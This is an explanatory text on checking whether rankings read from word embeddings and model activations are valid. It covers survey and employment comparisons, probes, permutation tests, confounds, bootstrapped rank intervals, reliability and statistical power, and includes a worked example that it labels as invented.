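In *The Geometry of Culture*, Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans compared axes for class, gender and race with a survey. In 2016 and 2017, they asked 398 people in the United States to rate 59 items, including foods, sports, vehicles and occupations, from 0 to 100 on each scale. They chose items that they expected to differ widely, which makes high correlations easier to reach. They then computed the correlations for three embeddings:

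| Text used to train the embedding | Class | Gender | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Books | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.27 |
| Google News | 0.58 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Web pages | 0.57 | 0.90 | 0.44 |

The gender axis did well in all three embeddings, but the result for race depended heavily on which embedding was used. In the books data, converting the text to lower case had removed two of the seven word pairs that defined the race axis, and "black" and "white" are also colours. Kozlowski and colleagues therefore left race out of their historical analysis.

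They also used a 1958 study in which 30 students rated common words on 20 scales, such as kind–cruel and rounded–angular. Axes from 1950s books correlated with the ratings on all 20 scales, with six correlations above 0.60. Correlations were generally lower on scales where the words' ratings differed little. A match on kind–cruel might still come from a general difference between good and bad, as discussed under correlated scales.

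In *When do Word Embeddings Accurately Reflect Surveys on our Beliefs about People?*, Joseph and Morgan (2020) asked 247 people about 57 kinds of person, such as "judge", "toddler" and "thug", on 17 dimensions including age, gender, race and strength, and compared the answers with word embeddings. How well the two matched depended more on the dimension than on the choice of embedding or formula. Here too, the match was better for gender than for race.

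Embeddings matched people's beliefs most closely on the dimensions that mattered most when 402 other people chose labels for someone in an imagined situation. They were most accurate for the kinds of person about whom the average belief was extreme and people agreed. So the ends of such a ranking are more trustworthy than the order in the middle.

Gender rankings of occupations can be compared with employment records, which don't depend on anyone's ratings. In 2018, Garg and colleagues scored occupations by comparing their distances from words for men and words for women, as *Word embedding for social sciences* explains. *Using word embeddings to investigate cultural biases* describes a strong correlation between these scores, taken from a Google News embedding, and employment figures. *Wide range screening of algorithmic bias in word embedding models* reports the same pattern for projections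 onto a gender axis, where occupations that employ more women are closer to the female end.

This is good evidence that the scores are related to gender, but not that they measure stereotypes. Texts could connect nurses with women because writers hold a stereotype or because most of the nurses they write about are women. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need occupations for which people's beliefs differ from the employment figures. Agreement on gender also doesn't imply agreement on other concepts. Joseph and Morgan note that Garg and colleagues' scores correlated at 0.65 with surveyed beliefs about gender but only at 0.15 with beliefs about ethnicity.

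A ranking's agreement with surveys or employment figures supports a claim about associations in the text or in the model's representations, but it doesn't show that the model uses those associations. For instance, BERT's final layer contained accurate information about phrase boundaries that wasn't necessary at that layer for predicting words.

### A scale for states of mind

Researchers often have no existing survey to compare with for whole sentences, so they create their own scale. For *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces*, Zhao (2025) collected 636 short sentences and assigned them to seven tiers, from "collapse" to "unity". Each sentence also has a score from −5 to 5. "I can't stop blaming myself for what happened" is in the lowest tier, and "Love doesn't ask why; it simply shines" is in the highest.

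Linear probes trained on 80% of the sentences predicted the scores of the rest with an R² of 0.63 to 0.79 in five models. None of 200 shuffles of the scores gave as high an R² in any model (p = 1/201 ≈ 0.005), so overfitting is very unlikely to explain the result.

Zhao also measured how much of the variance in the representations lies along the probe's direction. The share was between 1.63% and 4.82% across models, and in every model it was larger than for any of the 500 random directions. The random directions averaged between 0.049% and 0.259%, which reflects only the number of dimensions *d*, since 1/*d* is 0.049% for 2,048 dimensions and 0.26% for 384.

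Capturing more variance than these directions is only weak evidence that a direction represents states of mind. The first principal component of any dataset captures at least as much variance as any random direction, whatever it represents. Zhao's probe also tends to favour high-variance directions, because it penalises large weights and a direction with little variance needs large weights to be useful. This may be why directions fitted to shuffled scores also captured more variance than random ones, though much less than the direction fitted to the real scores. Some of the variance along the scale also exists because the sentences were deliberately written to range from despair to compassion.

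The comparison with word counts is more informative. A probe trained on only the words and two-word phrases in each sentence, with rarer ones weighted more heavily, reached an R² of 0.44. Vocabulary alone explains a good deal of the result, but all five models did better. This baseline is fairly weak, though, because it had only about 500 training sentences and can't treat "despair" and "hopelessness" as related unless both appeared in training with similar scores. Averaged word vectors would have been a stronger baseline.

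The probe's success on held-out sentences shows that it transfers within one collection, but not that it transfers to sentences from other sources. Zhao reports no ratings by independent judges, so the probe has been checked only against the scheme used to build the dataset. Zhao also doesn't compare the direction with related scales. The tiers run roughly from unpleasant to pleasant, and Zhao notes that higher tiers may use more contemplative phrasing, so the direction could be tracking pleasantness or phrasing. Zhao does not present the scores as a psychological measure and limits the conclusions to this set of annotations.

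### An order set by the prompt

Researchers can be sure of the right order by choosing it themselves. *Context is King* (David and Fomin, 2026) gave a language model a prompt saying that the calendar had changed and listing the seven days in a scrambled order that repeats after the last day. It then asked the model many questions about each day and averaged the activations at the last token of the prompt.

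A ring of seven days doesn't fit on a line, so David and Fomin compared distances instead of projection scores. If *i* and *j* are two days' positions in the list, the days are

min(|*i* − *j*|, 7 − |*i* − *j*|)

steps apart around the ring. The score is the Spearman correlation between these steps and the distances between the days' average activations, measured as 1 minus the cosine. Before computing the cosines, the researchers subtracted the mean of all seven averages, because the activations otherwise pointed in almost the same direction. In the largest Gemma model, with 31 billion parameters, the average score over ten scrambled calendars was 0.87 for the new order and −0.03 for the ordinary one.

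David and Fomin scored all 7! = 5,040 orders of the days against the activations from one scrambled calendar to see whether other orders would fit as well. The order in the prompt tied for first place, and they count 15 orders in the tie. Nearly all of these are the same ring, because starting on a different day or going backwards leaves every distance unchanged. Each ring therefore appears 14 times among the 5,040 orders. The number of tied orders should be a multiple of 14, so the count of 15 is probably off by one. There are only 360 different rings, and one picked at random would have about a 0.3% chance of being the best.

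A second check addresses anisotropy. David and Fomin kept the average activations but randomly reassigned the names of the days 2,000 times, which preserves every length and angle. All ten scrambled calendars passed, with p-values of at most 0.008 in both of the largest models. For seven days, this is hardly a separate test, because reassigning the names just tries another of the same 5,040 orders. The check adds more for the twelve months, which can form nearly 20 million different rings, and none of the 2,000 random assignments matched the real score.

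The strongest evidence comes from changing the order and checking whether the activations change with it. With the ordinary calendar in the prompt, the same model scored 0.87 for the ordinary order and −0.10 for a scrambled one. A survey can't easily provide this kind of discriminant evidence, because the words stay the same and only their order changes. Position in the list alone doesn't explain the result, since the activations placed the first and last days next to each other, as they are on the ring, even though they are furthest apart in the list.

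The finding also held for months, clock hours, zodiac signs, musical notes and everyday nouns with no natural order, but not for every model. A Qwen model with 9 billion parameters scored 0.10 for the new order of days and 0.44 for the ordinary one. Across eight models, the score had a rank correlation of 0.83 with how often the model correctly named the next day in the new order. This behavioural evidence supports the finding, but David and Fomin caution that larger models tend to do better on both measures.

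David and Fomin also tested whether the model uses what they had measured. They replaced the activation at one day's name with the activation for another day, for all 42 ordered pairs of days and two scrambled calendars. The 31-billion-parameter Gemma model always named the day that follows the substituted one in the order the prompt set. So the model combines the identity of the day with the order in the prompt. It may still not read that order from the ring of activations, and they acknowledge that they haven't found which part of the geometry carries it.

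### Is three the same in digits and fingers?

A direction can also work well on one kind of item and fail on another. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh, 2026) tests this with the direction from two to three in 46 image models. The images show handwritten digits, raised fingers, dots or computer-drawn spheres, with 100 images of each kind per number.

Within each kind, the researchers paired every image of two with a similar image of three and subtracted one representation from the other. They measured the cosine between each difference and the average of the others. To test transfer, they measured the cosine between the differences for one kind and the average difference for another. The baseline used differences between randomly chosen images.

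The direction beat the baseline in every test within a single kind of image, but in only 46.9% of tests between kinds. The perfect result within kinds is weak evidence that the models represent number, because handwritten threes also share a shape that twos don't have. A direction for that shape would pass the test on handwritten digits but wouldn't work on images of fingers.

Some models did much better than others. In a model trained on labelled images, eight of the twelve combinations of different kinds of image were no better than the baseline. In CLIP, which learns to match images with captions, all twelve beat it. But the cosines between CLIP's directions were only 0.08 to 0.29 across kinds, compared with 0.51 to 0.74 within a kind, so much of each direction was still specific to one kind of image.

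Even a direction that transfers can reflect something other than number. In SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, the transfer was strongest between dots and spheres, with cosines of 0.49 and 0.54. Adding a third dot or sphere also fills more of the picture, so the direction might partly measure area. Area is less likely to explain the transfer between digits and fingers, where the cosines were 0.30 and 0.39.

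Sonthalia and colleagues tested nine other contrasts in the same way. The direction from dog to horse carried over between photographs, sketches and other styles in 99.3% of tests, and the direction from young to old carried over between faces and hands in 94.6%. They suggest this is because the visual cues, such as wrinkles for age, stay the same. The direction from dry to wet beat the baseline in 97.8% of tests within one kind of object or scene, but in only 18.3% of tests between kinds. Someone who found a wetness direction in photographs of one kind of object or scene would therefore need to test it again before using it to rank photographs of another kind.

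## How can one ranking be checked from start to finish?

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a language model orders occupations by prestige. The numbers in this example are invented. The researcher picks eight seed words for each end of an axis, such as "eminent" and "menial", and subtracts the average activation of the low-prestige words from that of the high-prestige words. Projecting twenty occupations onto this axis gives a ranking that has a Spearman correlation of 0.62 with people's prestige ratings.

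### Chance and the choice of layer

If all orders of the twenty occupations were equally likely, the correlation would average zero with a standard deviation of 1/√19, or about 0.23. A correlation of 0.62 is 2.7 standard deviations above zero, and only about two in a thousand random orders would give a correlation at least that high.

Shuffling the sixteen seed words between the two ends 999 times produces eighteen axes that reach a correlation of 0.62, so p = (1 + 18)/1,000 = 0.019. This is about ten times the first estimate, because similar occupations move up and down the ranking together. The shuffled correlations have a standard deviation of roughly 0.30, which is what random orders of about twelve unrelated items would give.

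The researcher also tried eight layers and reported the best one. The Bonferroni correction multiplies the p-value by eight, which gives about 0.15. The less strict maximum-statistic method would probably give a value between 0.019 and 0.15. The researcher could have avoided the correction by choosing the layer with separate data. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (Said, Oguntade and colleagues, 2026) used ten topics to choose a layer for sentiment directions and fifteen others to test it.

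### Prestige or word frequency?

Texts may mention prestigious occupations more often than others. In the example, word frequency correlates at 0.70 with the projection scores and at 0.60 with the ratings. The partial correlation between scores and ratings, controlling for frequency, is

(0.62 − 0.70 × 0.60) / √((1 − 0.70²)(1 − 0.60²)) = 0.20 / 0.57 ≈ 0.35

With only twenty occupations, the 95% confidence interval for this figure runs from about −0.12 to 0.69, so frequency could explain all of the match or almost none of it.

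Real axes have the same problem. *Brain-Grounded Axes for Reading and Steering LLM States* (2025) tested 60 pairings of an axis with a set of word ratings, and 25 remained significant after a correction for multiple tests. The paper compares this with the three expected by chance, but that figure is for uncorrected tests at the 5% level, so the evidence against chance is stronger than the comparison suggests. But the correlations are tiny. The strongest example, for how concrete a word is, was −0.128, which accounts for under 2% of the variation. Another axis correlated at 0.114 with pleasantness but at 0.51 with the logarithm of word frequency, so "frequency" would describe it better than "pleasantness".

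### How certain is each place?

A different choice of seed words would have given a somewhat different ranking. To see how different, the researcher draws eight words with replacement from each end's list, so some words drop out and others repeat, and recomputes the ranking. Repeating this many times, which is called *bootstrapping*, gives a range of ranks for each occupation.

Suppose the twenty scores are spaced one unit apart, and resampling the seeds shifts each score independently with a standard deviation of three units. The third column of the table gives the range that contains an occupation's rank in 95% of resamples.

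| Place | Occupation | Range over resamples | Interval from pairwise comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | surgeon | 1–7 | 1–13 |
| 5 | architect | 1–11 | 1–17 |
| 10 | librarian | 4–16 | 1–20 |
| 11 | electrician | 5–17 | 1–20 |
| 20 | cleaner | 14–20 | 8–20 |

The librarian ranks above the electrician in only 59% of resamples, so their order is close to chance. The ranking as a whole is fairly stable, though. On average, 87% of all pairs keep their order, and a resampled ranking correlates at 0.90 with the original. Two occupations ten places apart keep their order 99% of the time.

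Even these wide ranges are too narrow as estimates of an occupation's true rank. Hall and Miller (2009), in *Using the bootstrap to quantify the authority of an empirical ranking*, show that the ordinary bootstrap fails when items are tied or nearly tied. Suppose two occupations are exactly tied. Any gap between their observed scores is noise, but the resamples scatter around that gap as if it were real. The share of resamples in which the first occupation leads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, so in one study out of ten, more than 95% of resamples would agree on which comes first. Collecting more data doesn't help, because the observed gap and the spread of the resamples shrink together. Hall and Miller suggest drawing smaller resamples. *An improvement of Tukey's HSD with application to ranking institutions* (2017) advises against using the bootstrap for ranks at all.

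The last column of the table uses a safer method, which Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues (2024) describe in *csranks*. It compares an item with every other item and counts only the differences that are significant after correction for the number of comparisons. If *a* items score significantly higher and *b* score significantly lower, the item's rank among *n* items lies between

*a* + 1 and *n* − *b*

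In the example, the difference between two scores has a standard error of √(3² + 3²), or 4.24. With nineteen comparisons, a difference must exceed about 2.9 standard errors, or 12.3 units, to be statistically significant. No occupation's score is that far from the librarian's, so the librarian could rank anywhere from first to last. Seven occupations score that far below the surgeon, so the surgeon must rank in the top thirteen.

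Chetverikov and colleagues applied the method to the 2018 PISA mathematics scores of 37 countries. The United Kingdom came 13th, but the interval for its rank ran from 7th to 23rd. Twelve countries could have been among the true top five. Ranks near the top and bottom were more certain, and Colombia's interval contained only last place.

Rankings from word embeddings can be just as uncertain. *Statistical Uncertainty in Word Embeddings* (Vallebueno, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2024) ranked healthcare occupations by their similarity to "doctor" in an embedding trained on twentieth-century American texts. The top three were statistically indistinguishable from one another, as were the fourth to tenth. The paper's intervals reflect how much data the embedding has on each word's neighbours, so rare words have wider intervals. A ranking that passes this check could still change if the documents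 were resampled, which tests whether a few texts determine the result, or if the seed words were resampled, which tests how much depends on the researcher's choice of words.

An unstable axis may have a few poorly chosen seed words. text2map's *Juxtaposing “Anchor” Terms* shows how to check for them by scoring each pair of opposites on how nearly parallel the difference between its word vectors is to the other pairs' differences. On a soft–hard axis, "soft" and "hard" scored 0.297, but "delicate" and "dense" scored −0.004, so the second pair contributes something unrelated to the others. The score alone isn't enough to choose a replacement, because the highest-scoring of 100 random words tried in place of "delicate" was "vomitous", which doesn't mean soft.

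### Reliability

*Reliability* is the extent to which a measure gives the same result when someone repeats it under slightly different conditions. To estimate it, the researcher can split the seed words into two halves, build an axis from each and correlate the two sets of scores. In the example, this correlation is 0.57. Each half has only half the seeds, so the Spearman–Brown formula adjusts the figure for the full axis:

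2*r* / (1 + *r*) = 1.14 / 1.57 ≈ 0.73

Unreliable scores limit how well a ranking can match anything else. If the prestige ratings have a reliability of 0.90, axis scores with a reliability of 0.73 would be expected to correlate with them at only about √(0.73 × 0.90), or 0.81, even if the axis measured nothing but prestige and random noise.

Du, Fang and Nguyen (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures*, tested how consistent words' gender bias scores were across 32 versions of each embedding, 23 gender pairs and three scoring formulas. The 32 versions differed only in the random seed used in training. Most words got consistent scores across these versions, although rare words were less reliable. Scores were also mostly consistent across gender pairs. The three formulas often disagreed by the paper's measure of consistency, but their word scores still correlated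 at 0.84 to 0.92. One possible reason is that the measure also penalises differences in scale between formulas, which don't affect a ranking.

The consistency across gender pairs seems to conflict with an earlier result. Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson (2020), in *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings*, scored 320 professions with ten gender pairs, one at a time. At most about a quarter of the professions were biased toward the same gender with every pair. By one formula, "surgeon" scored as male with she–he and female with woman–man.

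The two findings are compatible because averaging reduces noise, so an axis averaged over many pairs can be fairly reliable even if single pairs are not. Du and colleagues measured consistency with Cronbach's alpha, which estimates the reliability of the average over all pairs, and treated 0.7 as acceptable. With 23 pairs of similar variance, an alpha of 0.7 requires an average correlation between pairs of only 0.7/(23 − 22 × 0.7), or about 0.09. A change of sign also matters less for a ranking, since zero isn't a neutral point on these axes.

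For language models, researchers can compare directions computed from different samples. Said and colleagues computed sentiment directions in four models from pairs of a pleased and an annoyed message about the same topic. They split the topics in half many times, computed a direction from each half, and measured the cosine between the two. With last-token activations, the cosine averaged 0.74 to 0.87 for English, 0.59 to 0.76 for Hausa and 0.10 to 0.40 for Yoruba. Probes still predicted sentiment better than chance in all three languages, so better-than-chance prediction doesn't show that another sample would give the same direction.

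Comparing each resample's direction with the direction from the full dataset gives higher cosines than comparing directions from separate halves, because the resample and the full dataset share most of their examples. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) used the full-dataset comparison and counted directions with a mean cosine above 0.8 as stable. That threshold would be harder to reach with separate halves.

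A direction can be highly reliable and still have the wrong name. In one of the models that Said and colleagues tested, the most consistent direction for Yoruba had a split-half cosine of 0.943. But its cosine with a direction for sentence length was 0.997 in absolute value, so it was almost exactly a length direction.

### Which check addresses which explanation?

Another check is to test whether the ranking requires a language model. Suppose the same axis, built from fixed word embeddings, correlates at 0.58 with the ratings. The table lists each rival explanation with the check that addresses it.

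| Rival explanation | Check | Invented result | What a clear pass would support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | Shuffled seeds, corrected for the number of layers | p = 0.019 for one layer, 0.15 for eight | The order is related to the ratings |
| Dominant dimension | Axes that share the data's geometry, including those from shuffled seeds | 18 of 999 shuffled axes do as well | The match depends on this contrast between seeds |
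| Memorisation | Held-out occupations, or a direction fitted to random scores | Not needed, since the ratings played no part in building the axis | A fitted direction also orders new occupations |
| Input features | Fixed word vectors, or a network with random weights | Fixed vectors reach 0.58 | The model's layers improve the order |
| Confound | Partial correlation | 0.35, with an interval from −0.12 to 0.69 | Frequency doesn't explain the match |
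| Unstable seeds | Resampled seeds and pairwise comparisons | The librarian could rank anywhere | Individual places are meaningful |

Before any of these checks, the researcher can claim only that the occupations have this order along this axis at this layer. The shuffled seeds would support a relation to the ratings if the researcher had chosen the layer in advance, but the researcher chose it after searching through eight. Even with a layer chosen in advance, the frequency check would leave open whether the axis measures prestige. The resamples support placing surgeons above cleaners on the axis, whatever it measures, but not librarians above electricians. The ranking is a reasonable hypothesis to test on new occupations, but none of these checks shows that the model uses it.

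### How many items are enough?

A test with few items can easily miss a real relation, so a failed check doesn't show that the order is meaningless. The *power* of a test is the probability that it detects an effect of a given size, and researchers often aim for 80%. *Multimodal Physiological Responses During Sentence Recognition at Individualized Speech-in-Noise Thresholds*, a study of hearing, calculates what 80% power requires for correlations tested at the 5% level. With 19 cases, the smallest correlation detectable at that power is 0.60, and with 12 cases it is 0.73. Detecting a correlation of 0.50 takes about 30 cases, 0.40 takes 47 and 0.30 takes 85.

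The twenty occupations behave like about twelve independent ones, so the test can't reliably detect a correlation of 0.62 even for a single layer. The frequency check is even weaker. If the true partial correlation were 0.35, twenty independent occupations would give a significant result only about 31% of the time, and we would need about 63 to raise that to 80%.

Noisy scores increase the number of occupations needed. With the reliabilities in the example, a true correlation of 0.50 would typically appear as about 0.41, so the number needed would rise from 30 to about 46. More seed words or more raters can reduce this noise, but they don't add independent items. Adding twenty medical specialties doesn't add independent items either if they all move up and down the ranking with "surgeon".
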